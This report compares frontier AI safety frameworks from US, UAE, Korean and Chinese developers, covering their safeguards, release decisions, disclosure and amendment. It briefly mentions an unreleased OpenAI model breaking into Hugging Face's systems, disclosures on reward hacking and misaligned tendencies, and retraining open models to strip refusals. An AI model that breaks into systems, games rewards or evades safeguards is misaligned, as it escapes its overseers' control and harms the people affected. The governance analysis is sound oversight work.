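A general chatbot with few risks can be released directly to the public. A tool for biochemical research might be released only to qualified scientists, and would not be released at all if it needed strong guardrails.

For special systems with a high need for safeguards, Naver's framework says "do not deploy". Naver's 2024 press release instead says the company withholds any system with a high need for safeguards, whatever its purpose, until it has reduced the risks. The framework applies that rule to general systems. An analyst should code from the framework, because the press release describes a refusal to deploy special systems as a delay.

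The matrix covers only misuse. For loss of control, the 2024 text sets out a testing schedule but no safeguards. Naver's English web page confirms the schedule that secondary accounts had reported and adds that computing power can serve as a measure of performance. Naver doesn't say what it would do if a test found signs of danger.

In Version 2.0, Naver sorts services rather than models. Its "special domain" now means the areas that South Korea's AI law treats as high-impact. For services outside those areas, Naver considers how widely people will use them.

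| Type of service | Response |
|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating safety afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Establish suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad use | Establish suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow use, low impact | Establish safety measures, then respond to problems after launch |

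None of these responses involves withholding a service. Naver evaluates whether each service meets its safety standards, and it might well keep a service that failed off the market, but its framework doesn't state the standards or what happens when a service fails them. According to Edaily, a South Korean news outlet, Naver moved from a single standard based on performance to one that includes context, use and impact. The new approach suits a company that builds many services from several models, some of which come from other developers. But under this approach, a large jump in a model's abilities would not by itself trigger a stronger safeguard.

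### Measures in the institute framework's zones

The institute framework calls for stronger protections and a controlled release in the yellow zone, and for suspending development, deployment or both in the red zone.

The red-zone measure is clear, but the yellow-zone measures are harder to apply because Shanghai AI Laboratory's test reports describe them only in general terms. Developers would also need the yellow-zone measures most often, since most models reached the yellow zone for persuasion in 2025.

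Unlike most developers' frameworks, the 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests possible safeguards and reports how well they work. Having models play attacking and defending teams in repeated rounds improved the rate at which the defenders repaired software flaws. Training on less flawed data made models slightly more honest. Reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against unsafe habits they picked up from their own memories and tools.

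Some of these results don't address the risks that put a model in a zone. The laboratory's training method for persuasion makes models harder to persuade, which helps when one AI system tries to manipulate another, but it doesn't make them less able to persuade people. Similarly, repairing software flaws protects the systems a model might attack but doesn't reduce the model's hacking ability.

### Whether the US texts are more specific

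The table below covers the four questions for each document. "Not found" means the laboratory's test reports or published accounts of the TC260 framework don't settle the question. The table leaves out Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate compliance documents.

| Document | Measure named | Tied to a threshold | Standard of adequacy | Outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2.2) | Partial | Present | Present | Partial |
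| OpenAI, High | Present | Present | Partial | Partial |
| OpenAI, Critical | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Google | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial |
| Meta (earlier framework) | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial |
| xAI | Partial | Absent | Present | Partial |
| G42, levels 2 and 3 | Present | Partial | Present | Partial |
| G42, level 4 | Absent | Partial | Present | Partial |
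| Naver, 2024 text | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Naver, Version 2.0 | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Institute framework | Partial | Present | Not found | No developer bound |
| TC260 framework 3.0 | Present | Tied to types of risk | Not found | No developer bound |
| Industry commitments | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

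US texts are usually more specific, though xAI's framework is the main exception. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

This criticism applies even though xAI calls its numbers criteria for deployment, because they measure how well the finished model behaves. A limit of 1 in 20 answers shows whether refusals work, not whether the model has become capable enough to need stronger protection. xAI also doesn't say what happens if a model exceeds the limit. In terms of the four questions, xAI has a standard of adequacy but no capability threshold that triggers a safeguard.

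Unlike xAI, G42 gives no numbers, but it links its safeguard levels to its capability thresholds, names measures at levels 2 and 3, and states what follows if it can't reach the required level. The link is partial because the descriptions don't match particular test results to particular levels. An engineer at G42 would still know more about what to do after a worrying test than an engineer at xAI. Outsiders could check xAI more easily, at least on honesty, because anyone with access to the model can run MASK. xAI's biology and chemistry questions are internal.

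OpenAI's provisions for models at its High level are more complete than G42's, and so were Anthropic's in Version 2.2. But OpenAI's Critical level resembles G42's level 4. Both describe the most dangerous models the companies can foresee, but name no safeguards and leave them for later. Google does somewhat better, giving examples of measures even for its highest security level, such as isolating the weights and improving data-centre security.

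No document gives outsiders a full way to check whether a company has applied its safeguards. Outsiders can see whether the company has released a model, and they can try to get past the model's refusals. But they depend on the company to tell them how it stores the weights and which tier it assigned to a model.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Most deployment safeguards are ineffective for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, and people who have downloaded the model don't need those servers. They can also retrain it to remove refusals. Security safeguards against theft of the weights serve no purpose once the weights are published.

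Publication is also permanent. If someone finds a jailbreak in a closed model, the developer can fix it or withdraw the model, but no developer can recall an open model from everyone who has copied it. Before publishing, a developer therefore has to consider what people could do with the model years later, when they may have better tools.

Safeguards within the weights are more likely to survive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes methods intended to keep dangerous abilities out of a model altogether. Developers can remove hazardous material from the training data or make a trained model "unlearn" it. Someone could later teach the model the missing knowledge, but that would take the right data and some skill, whereas they might remove a refusal fairly easily.

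The frameworks treat publication in different ways:

- **G42** mentions open-source release only at security level 1. This implies that it would not publish the weights of a more dangerous model, although the summary contains no explicit ban.
- **Meta**, in its earlier framework, had a similar rule. It would not release high-risk models, and security for moderate-risk ones depended on how it planned to release them.
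- **Google** can publish the weights of a model at any critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It gives no method for comparing them.
- **OpenAI** and the **institute framework** take publication into account when they test or classify a model.
- **TC260** lists the problems with open models among its risks, and the industry commitments ask for safety measures for open-source releases.
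- **Naver** does not discuss publishing weights in either version. Restricting a system to authorised users would not work if the weights were public.

G42 is stricter than Google on this point. Google's exception could matter in practice because Google already publishes the weights of its Gemma models, although there is no evidence that those models are near a critical level.

The problem is especially important for Chinese developers. Seven of the 13 models in Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 tests had open weights, and Chinese companies made six of them. The report also cites an estimate that open models accounted for about a third of use in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. A US-style framework built around access controls would not suit these developers unless they stopped publishing the weights of their most capable models or relied on safeguards within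 the weights.

### Safeguards without a published framework

In 2026, two Chinese developers adopted safeguards without a public framework requiring them. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot AI's Kimi models had limits on cyber offence. The frameworks above include similar measures. G42 lists phased release at deployment level 3, and US companies train models to refuse help with cyberattacks.

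An outsider could partly observe both measures, by noting who gets access at each stage or by asking a Kimi model for help with an attack. But neither developer has published a threshold that required its measure or a standard for judging whether it was enough, so Z.ai could release its next model to everyone at once without breaking a public promise.

Both measures would also be less effective for open-weight models, and both companies have published weights before, including those of GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2. A staged release gives the developer time to find problems only until it publishes the weights. After that, limits on cyber offence work only if they are built into the model and users don't train them away.

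## Who decides whether a model is safe enough

Many safeguards in these frameworks depend on someone's judgement. Google releases a model at a critical level only if the remaining risk is "acceptable", and OpenAI only if its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Whoever makes that judgement may be under pressure to release the model before a rival does, so it matters whether anyone else can stop the release.

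### Five steps in a release decision

A full procedure has five steps:

1. Staff or outside experts test the model and write up the results.
2. Reviewers recommend whether to release it and with which safeguards.
3. Someone with authority decides.
4. A higher body can block the release if it disagrees.
5. Someone checks afterwards whether the company followed its own procedure.

The table covers only authority inside companies. "Not stated" means that, on the Future of Life Institute's reading, the developer's framework does not assign the step to anyone. Governments can also intervene. According to the institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release.

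| Developer | Tests | Recommends | Decides | Can block an approved release | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal teams | Not stated | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one situation | Board and Trust; yearly outside review |
| OpenAI | Preparedness team and outside testers | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Board's Safety and Security Committee | The same committee |
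| Google DeepMind | Internal teams and outside testers | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Teams under the Director of Alignment and Risk | Research, product and other reviewers | Chief AI Officer | Not stated | Internal governance function |
| xAI | Internal staff | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
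| G42 | Business units; separate teams for frontier models | Two committees | The same committees and the Responsible AI Team | Review Committee | Review Committee; outside auditors |
| Naver | Not found | Working group (unconfirmed) | Board of directors (unconfirmed) | Not found | Not found |
| ByteDance | New safety department | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

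Outside testers appear in two rows, but they only supply evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their published reports include about outsiders' findings.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gives the decision to two people. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, approves development and deployment decisions based on risk assessments. The chief executive makes the final judgement on whether an assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may do with the model. If the two disagree, the chief executive apparently prevails.

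The officer who approves decisions under the policy also proposes changes to it, interprets it, reviews major contracts and receives reports of non-compliance. Anthropic slightly reduces the resulting conflict of interest by letting staff report non-compliance to someone else, including a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above these executives. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. Normally, the chief executive and the officer approve a Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from Anthropic's models, and then send their decision to the board and the Trust. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether either body could veto the decision.

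The exception concerns the argument that Anthropic's own model adds little risk because other companies' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find the argument attractive. But if the chief executive and the officer judge whether the argument played a major role, they also decide whether the directors and trustees get a vote.

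Another gap concerns models released between Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. When such a model is much more capable, Anthropic explains in its system card how the release affects the earlier analysis. The approval rule applies to the Risk Report, so it is uncertain whether the board and the Trust would have to approve the release beforehand.

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Preparedness team compiles one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several parts of the company, reviews both and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. This group placed the reasoning version of GPT-5 at the High threshold.

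The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the group. The group's advice would then become a veto, so executives could no longer dismiss a warning to meet a launch date. The group would still not be independent, because its members would work for the company whose product they could block.

OpenAI already has a stronger check in the board's Safety and Security Committee, which "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action". No other US company in the table gives a body above its executives such broad written power. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has a large financial interest in the company's success, with a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025. That doesn't mean committee members gain personally from a release.

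The committee can use its power only if it learns about a problem in time, and staff may be using a model widely before anyone considers a public release. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers completed their safety tests after broad deployment inside the company. The institute recommends assessing the risks of internal use before such deployment. This would have been useful in the case of the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face in July.

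### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind used to be more specific about who decides. In version 2.0 of its framework, it named three councils that might review and approve plans for dealing with a dangerous model: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The Future of Life Institute's numbering splits the second council's name in two, so a reader could miscount them.

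In version 3.1, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release. Google also promises legal, compliance and safety reviews, and a way to escalate difficult cases. The three councils may still fill this role, but Google could now assign it to a different body without changing the framework. The institute could not tell which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of executives, and found no dedicated risk officer or board-level risk committee in the framework.

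Meta names its decision-makers. Research and product teams review the remaining risk, joined by reviewers from other fields when needed. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. According to another part of the institute's summary, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval, so the director probably can't release a model alone.

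Meta's Chief AI Officer oversees the whole evaluation process, supervises the director who runs it and approves the release. This makes it easy to know whom to blame, but it concentrates power in one person. The company's board oversees product and regulatory compliance, but Meta's framework doesn't specify whether the board can stop a model.

xAI's framework has the least to offer on this question. xAI assigns "risk owners" to deal with particular risks but doesn't identify who approves a release or who could block one. It also reserves the right to go ahead when expected benefits outweigh the risks found by a benchmark, without naming the person who weighs them. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, six months after the date on the framework, so a new owner now has authority over xAI that the document doesn't mention.

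Few frameworks describe a senior executive whose main job is risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on this and found a median of 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without much detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors. These scores rate only the documents, so a company could have a powerful risk officer it has never described in public, though outsiders couldn't hold that officer to unwritten duties.

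### G42's Governance Board

When G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, it announced a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee compliance, risk assessments and model safeguards (G42 (2025)). Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) named the four people leading it:

| Person | Post at G42 in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Andrew Jackson | Chief Responsible AI Officer |
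| Adele O'Herlihy | Head of Responsible AI |
| Martin Edelman | General Counsel |
| Alexander Trafton | Head of Technology Risk |

G42 described its governance as independent, but the four board members it named were all company officers. Their posts gave them some distance from product teams, because a general counsel or a head of technology risk is supposed to notice problems that a sales department has reason to ignore. They still worked for the group whose releases they were reviewing. G42 didn't say in its announcement whether the board had other members, so it may have had an outside member.

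Jackson, G42's Responsible AI Officer, had the most awkward position. According to the trade magazine Intelligent CIO Middle East, he was also chief executive of Inception, a G42 company that develops AI products. G42 built its safety evaluation suite there too. As the board's first-named leader, he therefore had responsibilities for products, for the tests and for the body that judged the results. He would have understood the technology well, but G42 would have needed someone else to take his place in decisions about Inception's models.

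The board may have since changed its name and perhaps its members. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published in October 2025, describes a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee that oversees "model compliance, safety protocols, and incident response". Aletihad had listed the same three duties for the board, so the committee is probably its successor. However, G42's undated web summary refers to the Governance Board. The report doesn't name the committee's members, and elsewhere it gives the committee a slightly different name. There is no firm evidence on whether all four board members still serve.

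The October structure has several more layers:

- Responsible AI Ambassadors, appointed by the heads of business units, carry out risk assessments in their own units. Independent teams test frontier and other high-risk models.
- The frontier committee evaluates and approves sensitive, frontier and high-risk uses.
- The Review Committee evaluates AI products across the group. It can ask for more safeguards and, "in extreme cases", halt a project.
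- The Responsible AI Team runs the process from day to day and signs off projects.
- The Executive Council sets strategy and policy and reports to G42's board of directors. It takes its authority from the group's chief executive.

The Review Committee's power to halt projects is the most important item on this list. G42 calls the committee independent and free of conflicts of interest with any team in the group. That makes it independent of the product teams, but G42 doesn't explain in the report whether the chief executive or the Executive Council could reverse a halt.

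G42 has also given approval powers to too many bodies. Both committees approve systems, and the Responsible AI Team signs off projects. A frontier model needs a review by both committees and a sign-off before it goes live, so any of the three may be able to stop it. But the report doesn't make clear whose decision is final if the frontier committee approves a model and the Review Committee wants to halt it.

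G42 can also grant temporary exceptions to its responsible AI policy. A business leader who expects to depart from the policy must ask for approval in advance under the group's risk management rules. Written exceptions are better than unrecorded ones, but their value depends on who grants them. A risk manager outside the responsible AI structure could end up with more practical power over a release than the committees.

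G42 had not finished setting up this structure by October 2025. It had written terms of reference for the Executive Council, the top body, and called the Council "ready to actively engage", which suggests that the Council had done little or no work by then.

### Naver's route to the board

Naver's 2024 framework is usually described as having a working group that considers AI risks and passes serious ones to the board of directors. If this is correct, Naver goes further than most companies in this comparison, because its directors would make the decision themselves instead of hearing about it later. But this process is unconfirmed. Before coding it, an analyst should check in the governance chapter whether every risky system goes to the board or only those the working group selects, whether the board can refuse a release, and whether the Korean and English editions agree.

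Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) devotes at most a page to governance, since its contents list shows that chapter and the next both starting on page 7. Version 2.0 has separate single-page chapters on governance and on CHEC 2.0, an internal consultation process that covers ethics and safety. The word "consultation" suggests that the process offers advice rather than a veto. Version 2.0 may also have changed how matters reach the board, because it deals with services more than models, and directors are unlikely to consider every new service.

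Naver has given safety work to at least two offices. In January 2024, it set up a Future AI Center that reported directly to its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon (Asia Business Daily). The centre was responsible for both advancing AI technology and making it safer. Reporting to the chief executive gives a safety team influence, but this team's safety work could conflict with its development work. Naver names its AI Safety Center as the framework's manager on the covers of both versions. That centre would have less of a conflict if it doesn't also develop models, but managing the framework doesn't give it power over a launch.

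### Safety teams at the Chinese developers

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given a safety team or committee power over releases. A body has that power only if the company needs its consent to release a model, or if it can stop a release that others have approved. A large safety team without that power may still write tests, train models to refuse dangerous requests and warn executives, but the executives can ignore its warnings.

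In October 2026, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced in an internal email that it was creating a safety department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reported that Yan Lin would lead the department and answer directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. ByteDance moved its Responsible AI team and some staff from its chat-model team into the new department.

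The team's work covers rules for model behaviour, safety tests, alignment training (making models follow human intentions and safety limits), protective systems and risk monitoring. It will focus on AI agents and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and will work with outside researchers and evaluators. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reported that Seed wanted to hire ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and had promised the team computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams.

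This is a serious investment. The computing power may matter more than the ten jobs, because a safety team can't test a large model properly without it. Neither report mentions a right to block or delay a release. Yan's direct line to Wu would let him raise a concern quickly, but Wu also runs the unit that builds the models. If they disagreed about a launch, nothing public suggests that Yan could appeal to anyone above Wu.

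According to the reports, ByteDance's Seed is the first Chinese frontier laboratory with a separate department of this kind, while others have mostly put safety under company-wide security and compliance. Whether Seed is first depends on what counts as such a department, because Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute earlier in 2026 that it had a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff. Z.ai described the centre's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers, so Seed may still be the first with a department that also prepares for catastrophic risks.

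Z.ai has disclosed more about how it handles emergencies than about how it decides on releases. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, the company, then called Zhipu, reported a documented emergency plan with a named incident commander, staff on duty around the clock, and the ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours. In 2026 it reported holding at least one full emergency drill in the past year. The commander is the clearest example of assigned safety authority at a Chinese developer. But the role begins only after something has gone wrong, and the company's answers don't show whether the commander can withdraw a model without an executive's approval.

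These answers come from the company and can change. In 2025, Zhipu treated information about its safety teams as confidential, but a year later it described its Safety Center. An analyst should therefore record the year of each answer.

Much less is known about Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't answer the 2026 survey. No public information shows whether Alibaba's model team or its security team would prevail if they disagreed over a release. DeepSeek has no publicly known body with authority over release. Both companies, like Z.ai, have signed the industry commitments, pledging to designate a leader responsible for AI security and safety and set up specialised teams to assess risks. A company could do both and still leave the release decision entirely to its product managers.

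Listed companies usually describe their board committees and major risks in prospectuses and annual reports, so an analyst can check these for wording that gives a committee power over a model's release. A general risk committee that reviews finance and data protection would not count, even if its remit includes AI.

### Who assigns a zone in the institute framework

The institute framework recommends a response for each zone, from routine release in green to suspension in red. Executives who adopted these rules would have less room to argue about how to respond to a result than under Google's test of "acceptable" risk.

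The choice of zone is still open to argument because it depends partly on the deployment environment, which a company that wanted to release a model could describe as safer than it was. The person who assigns the zone therefore has much of the power over release. A developer adopting the framework would need to give that job to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch, and state who could challenge the result.

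Shanghai AI Laboratory assigned the zones itself when it tested other companies' models in 2025. As an outside body, it was less exposed to most of those developers' commercial pressures than any internal committee in the table, but no developer had agreed to act on its findings.

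## Disclosure, government reporting and amendment

Outsiders do not sit on these committees, so they can judge a release decision only from what the developer publishes. A government may learn more if the developer has promised to report to it. Outsiders and governments also need to know whether the developer has changed its rules since making that promise.

### What the US developers promise to publish

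OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to publish its findings for major deployments, including what it tested, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or its intellectual property. The promise covers only deployments, so OpenAI went beyond it in August 2026 by announcing its findings about Astra before releasing the model.

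Anthropic also publishes on a schedule. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an essay on a personal website, describes the current Responsible Scaling Policy as organised around recurring Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, with executive approval and external review. Because Risk Reports are due every three to six months, an outsider can tell when one is late. Under OpenAI's promise, nothing is due until a major deployment, and the company can use a model internally for months before that.

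METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers to adapt, provides for publishing summaries of the framework and of model reports "as necessary". A developer that copied this qualification could publish nothing, on the grounds that publication was not necessary.

### G42's transparency report

In a February 2025 press release, G42 promised a transparency report with key safety insights and risk assessments. G42 published the report that October, but it contained much less than promised.

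In the report, G42 describes three kinds of risk assessment, done before it develops, deploys or buys a system. It explains what assessors look for and which committee reads the result. But it doesn't publish a completed assessment, and the body of the report has no results from biological or cyber tests. The figures it gives are about activity, such as the 92% of full-time staff who had completed basic AI training and the more than forty questions in the checklist for buying AI systems. A reader can't tell from any of this whether a G42 model has come near a capability threshold.

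G42's transparency report is also misleading because it includes a threshold that the framework doesn't appear to have. In the report, G42 writes that the framework has clear thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and "autonomous decision-making risks". The list of thresholds that METR reproduces has only the first two. In its web summary, *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, G42 calls autonomous operation a potential future addition.

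Some test results may be available on the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform that G42 launched when it published the framework. It measures models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The transparency report's section on G42's evaluation tools covers a medical leaderboard, an Arabic one and criteria for energy systems, but not the X-Risks Leaderboard. An analyst would need to check that platform before recording that G42 has published no results.

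G42's promise of annual external reviews is harder to assess. Eight months after making it, the company still wrote that "we will conduct annual external governance audits" and named no auditor. It plans to update the transparency report every year, so the second edition was due in October 2026 and would be the natural place to report the first audit's findings.

Naver's 2024 framework scheduled tests every three months, so the company should have completed about eight rounds before Version 2.0 replaced that text in July 2026. It is unclear whether Naver published any of the results, and checking would require searching its Korean model reports as well as the English ones.

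### What Chinese developers disclose about their models

Chinese developers without a framework can still publish risk information when they release a model. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades give a rough idea of how much they publish. The "risk assessment" grade covers the tests a company has run, including tests by outsiders. The "information sharing" grade is broader and includes system prompts, incident reports and public policy work.

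| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |

The three leading US companies are well ahead, but the other companies' grades don't divide neatly by country. xAI has the same grade for information sharing as Z.ai and Alibaba, and the French company Mistral has the same two grades as DeepSeek. The F grades for risk assessment are more relevant here, because US system cards contribute to frontier safety mainly by reporting tests for dangerous capabilities.

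The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Z.ai's most informative disclosure. In August, Z.ai announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

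That admission is more candid than most companies are about their own products, but the announcement was partly an advertisement. Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the model's hacking skill, but not any ability to help with biological weapons.

In its account of Astra, OpenAI named the threshold, described the ability that met it and stated the result. Z.ai described an ability of GLM-5.3 and a precaution, but gave no threshold connecting them. Readers learn that GLM-5.3 was dangerous enough for Z.ai to delay publishing the weights, but not how much safer it would have had to be for Z.ai to publish them immediately.

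The best-known disclosures from the other two companies, Alibaba's on misaligned tendencies and DeepSeek's on reward hacking, are relevant to loss of control but don't show how much a model would help someone planning an attack.

Outside testers supply some of the missing information. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models from all three companies. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform. In May it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These testers normally get a model when everyone else does, so their findings come too late to affect the release.

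### When a developer tells a government

A developer could promise to alert a government when a model becomes dangerous or when something has gone wrong. The Anthropic and Google clauses below cover the first case.

| Document | Event | Who is told | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Version 2.2 | A model needs protection above the ASL-2 standard, Anthropic's baseline | "a relevant U.S. Government entity" | "will notify" |
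| Google, version 3.0 | A model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety | "appropriate government authorities" | "aim to share" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No commitment, judging by the Future of Life Institute's recommendation | No one named | None |
| G42, web summary | No event given | Industry partners, who receive threat intelligence | "Sharing" |

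The government notification clause in Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework was the strongest. It depended on the model's capability, so Anthropic would have had to notify the government even if its safeguards were excellent, but it named no agency and set no deadline. Anthropic has since replaced Version 2.2, and an analyst would need to check both of its current documents for an equivalent clause.

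Google's clause is weaker in three ways. Google only aims to share the information, and only where sharing would help make frontier AI safer. Most importantly, the clause covers only unmitigated risk. If Google decides that its safeguards are adequate for a model at a critical level, the clause doesn't call for telling the government, which then can't dispute that decision.

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a threshold. This commitment would have made little practical difference for Astra, because OpenAI told the public. It would matter more for a model that OpenAI preferred not to disclose.

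G42's web summary mentions industry partners and collaboration with regulators, but does not specify any event that would lead G42 to alert a regulator. In its transparency report, G42 recognises that oversight lies with the UAE's Ministry of AI, but it describes escalating breaches only within the group, first to the business owners and then to risk staff and committees.

Clauses that require reporting when a model reaches a capability threshold don't cover serious incidents. A model could break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, without having reached any threshold. METR's framework template includes serious-incident reporting, with deadlines that depend on severity. Laws in California and the European Union now require some reporting of this kind, whatever a company's framework contains.

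### How often the frameworks change

METR found an update policy in all twelve frameworks it examined in December 2025. OpenAI and Google each promise a review at least once a year. G42 promised to "continuously refine" its framework but gave no interval.

A promise to review is also weaker than it sounds. OpenAI could review its framework, decide that it was still adequate and leave it unchanged, and outsiders could not tell whether the review had taken place.

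Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the board to approve changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and required Anthropic to publish the new text before it took effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews and makes recommendations on both proposed changes to its framework and model releases, so the leadership that decides whether to release a model can also change the rules for releasing it.

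| Document | Current text | Earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.2, April 2026 | Version 2.2, in force in December 2025 |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2, April 2026 | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 | First version, December 2023 |
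| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Draft, February 2025 |
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | None known |
| Naver, AI Safety Framework | Version 2.0, July 2026 | June 2024 |
| Institute framework | Version 1.0, July 2025 | None |
| Industry commitments | July 2025 | December 2024 |
| TC260 framework | Version 3.0, September 2026 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |

TC260 has updated its framework most regularly, publishing a new edition every September since 2024. Among the companies, Google has revised its framework about every seven months, while Naver went more than two years without a revision and then rewrote nearly all of its framework.

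When an industry group amends a pledge, the list of signatories can change too. DeepSeek signed the industry commitments in December 2024, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that the company was absent from the second round in 2025. If DeepSeek never joined that round, its commitment is still the 2024 text. That text includes an undertaking, missing from the 2025 edition, to assess "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as agents. DeepSeek may therefore have a stronger commitment on loss of control than the companies that signed the 2025 edition.

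### Clauses about competitors

Some US developers reserve the right to relax their requirements if a rival acts first. OpenAI's clause in the Preparedness Framework is the most detailed. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then lower its own safeguards for that risk on three conditions:

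- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge publicly that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The second condition is the most useful to outsiders because it makes the decision public. The third requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, although OpenAI could still weaken them a lot if the rival had almost none. OpenAI itself judges whether the first condition is met.

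Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, under which the company would have acknowledged the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and pressed the US government to regulate. Under its current policy, the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this kind of argument. Google's comparisons with other companies' models and security have much the same effect, but Google, unlike OpenAI, is not required to announce that it has relaxed anything.

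The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the pauses leading companies called for in 2026 also depended on rivals. Each pause would take effect only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to stop first, and their proposals didn't define what would start or end a pause.

### A US revision: Google's versions 2.0 and 3.0

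Google published version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February 2025 and version 3.0 that September. Both texts are still available, so readers can compare them. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that critical capability levels "can be determined by" a certain method of analysis. In version 3.0, as METR quotes it, they "are determined by" that method. The new wording states how Google sets thresholds rather than how it could set them, which gives outsiders a little more to hold it to.

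In a second small change to the same passage, version 3.0 refers to "frontier AI models or systems" that may pose a heightened risk, where version 2.0 refers to "AI models or systems". The two texts don't show why Google added "frontier". It may have been tidying the language, since the document was always about frontier models, or it may have wanted to exclude smaller models with one dangerous skill.

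Larger changes are easier to trace. Version 3.0 of Google's framework includes a section on past updates and changes, and Google staff explained the new manipulation level in a blog post. But developers choose what goes in their own change logs, so readers still need the old text to find any changes left out.

Comparing versions also requires the complete old text. AGORA's archived copy of version 2.0 omits the introduction and notes, and may lack tables. A reader who compared it with the full version 3.0 could mistake a table that was already in version 2.0 for a new commitment.

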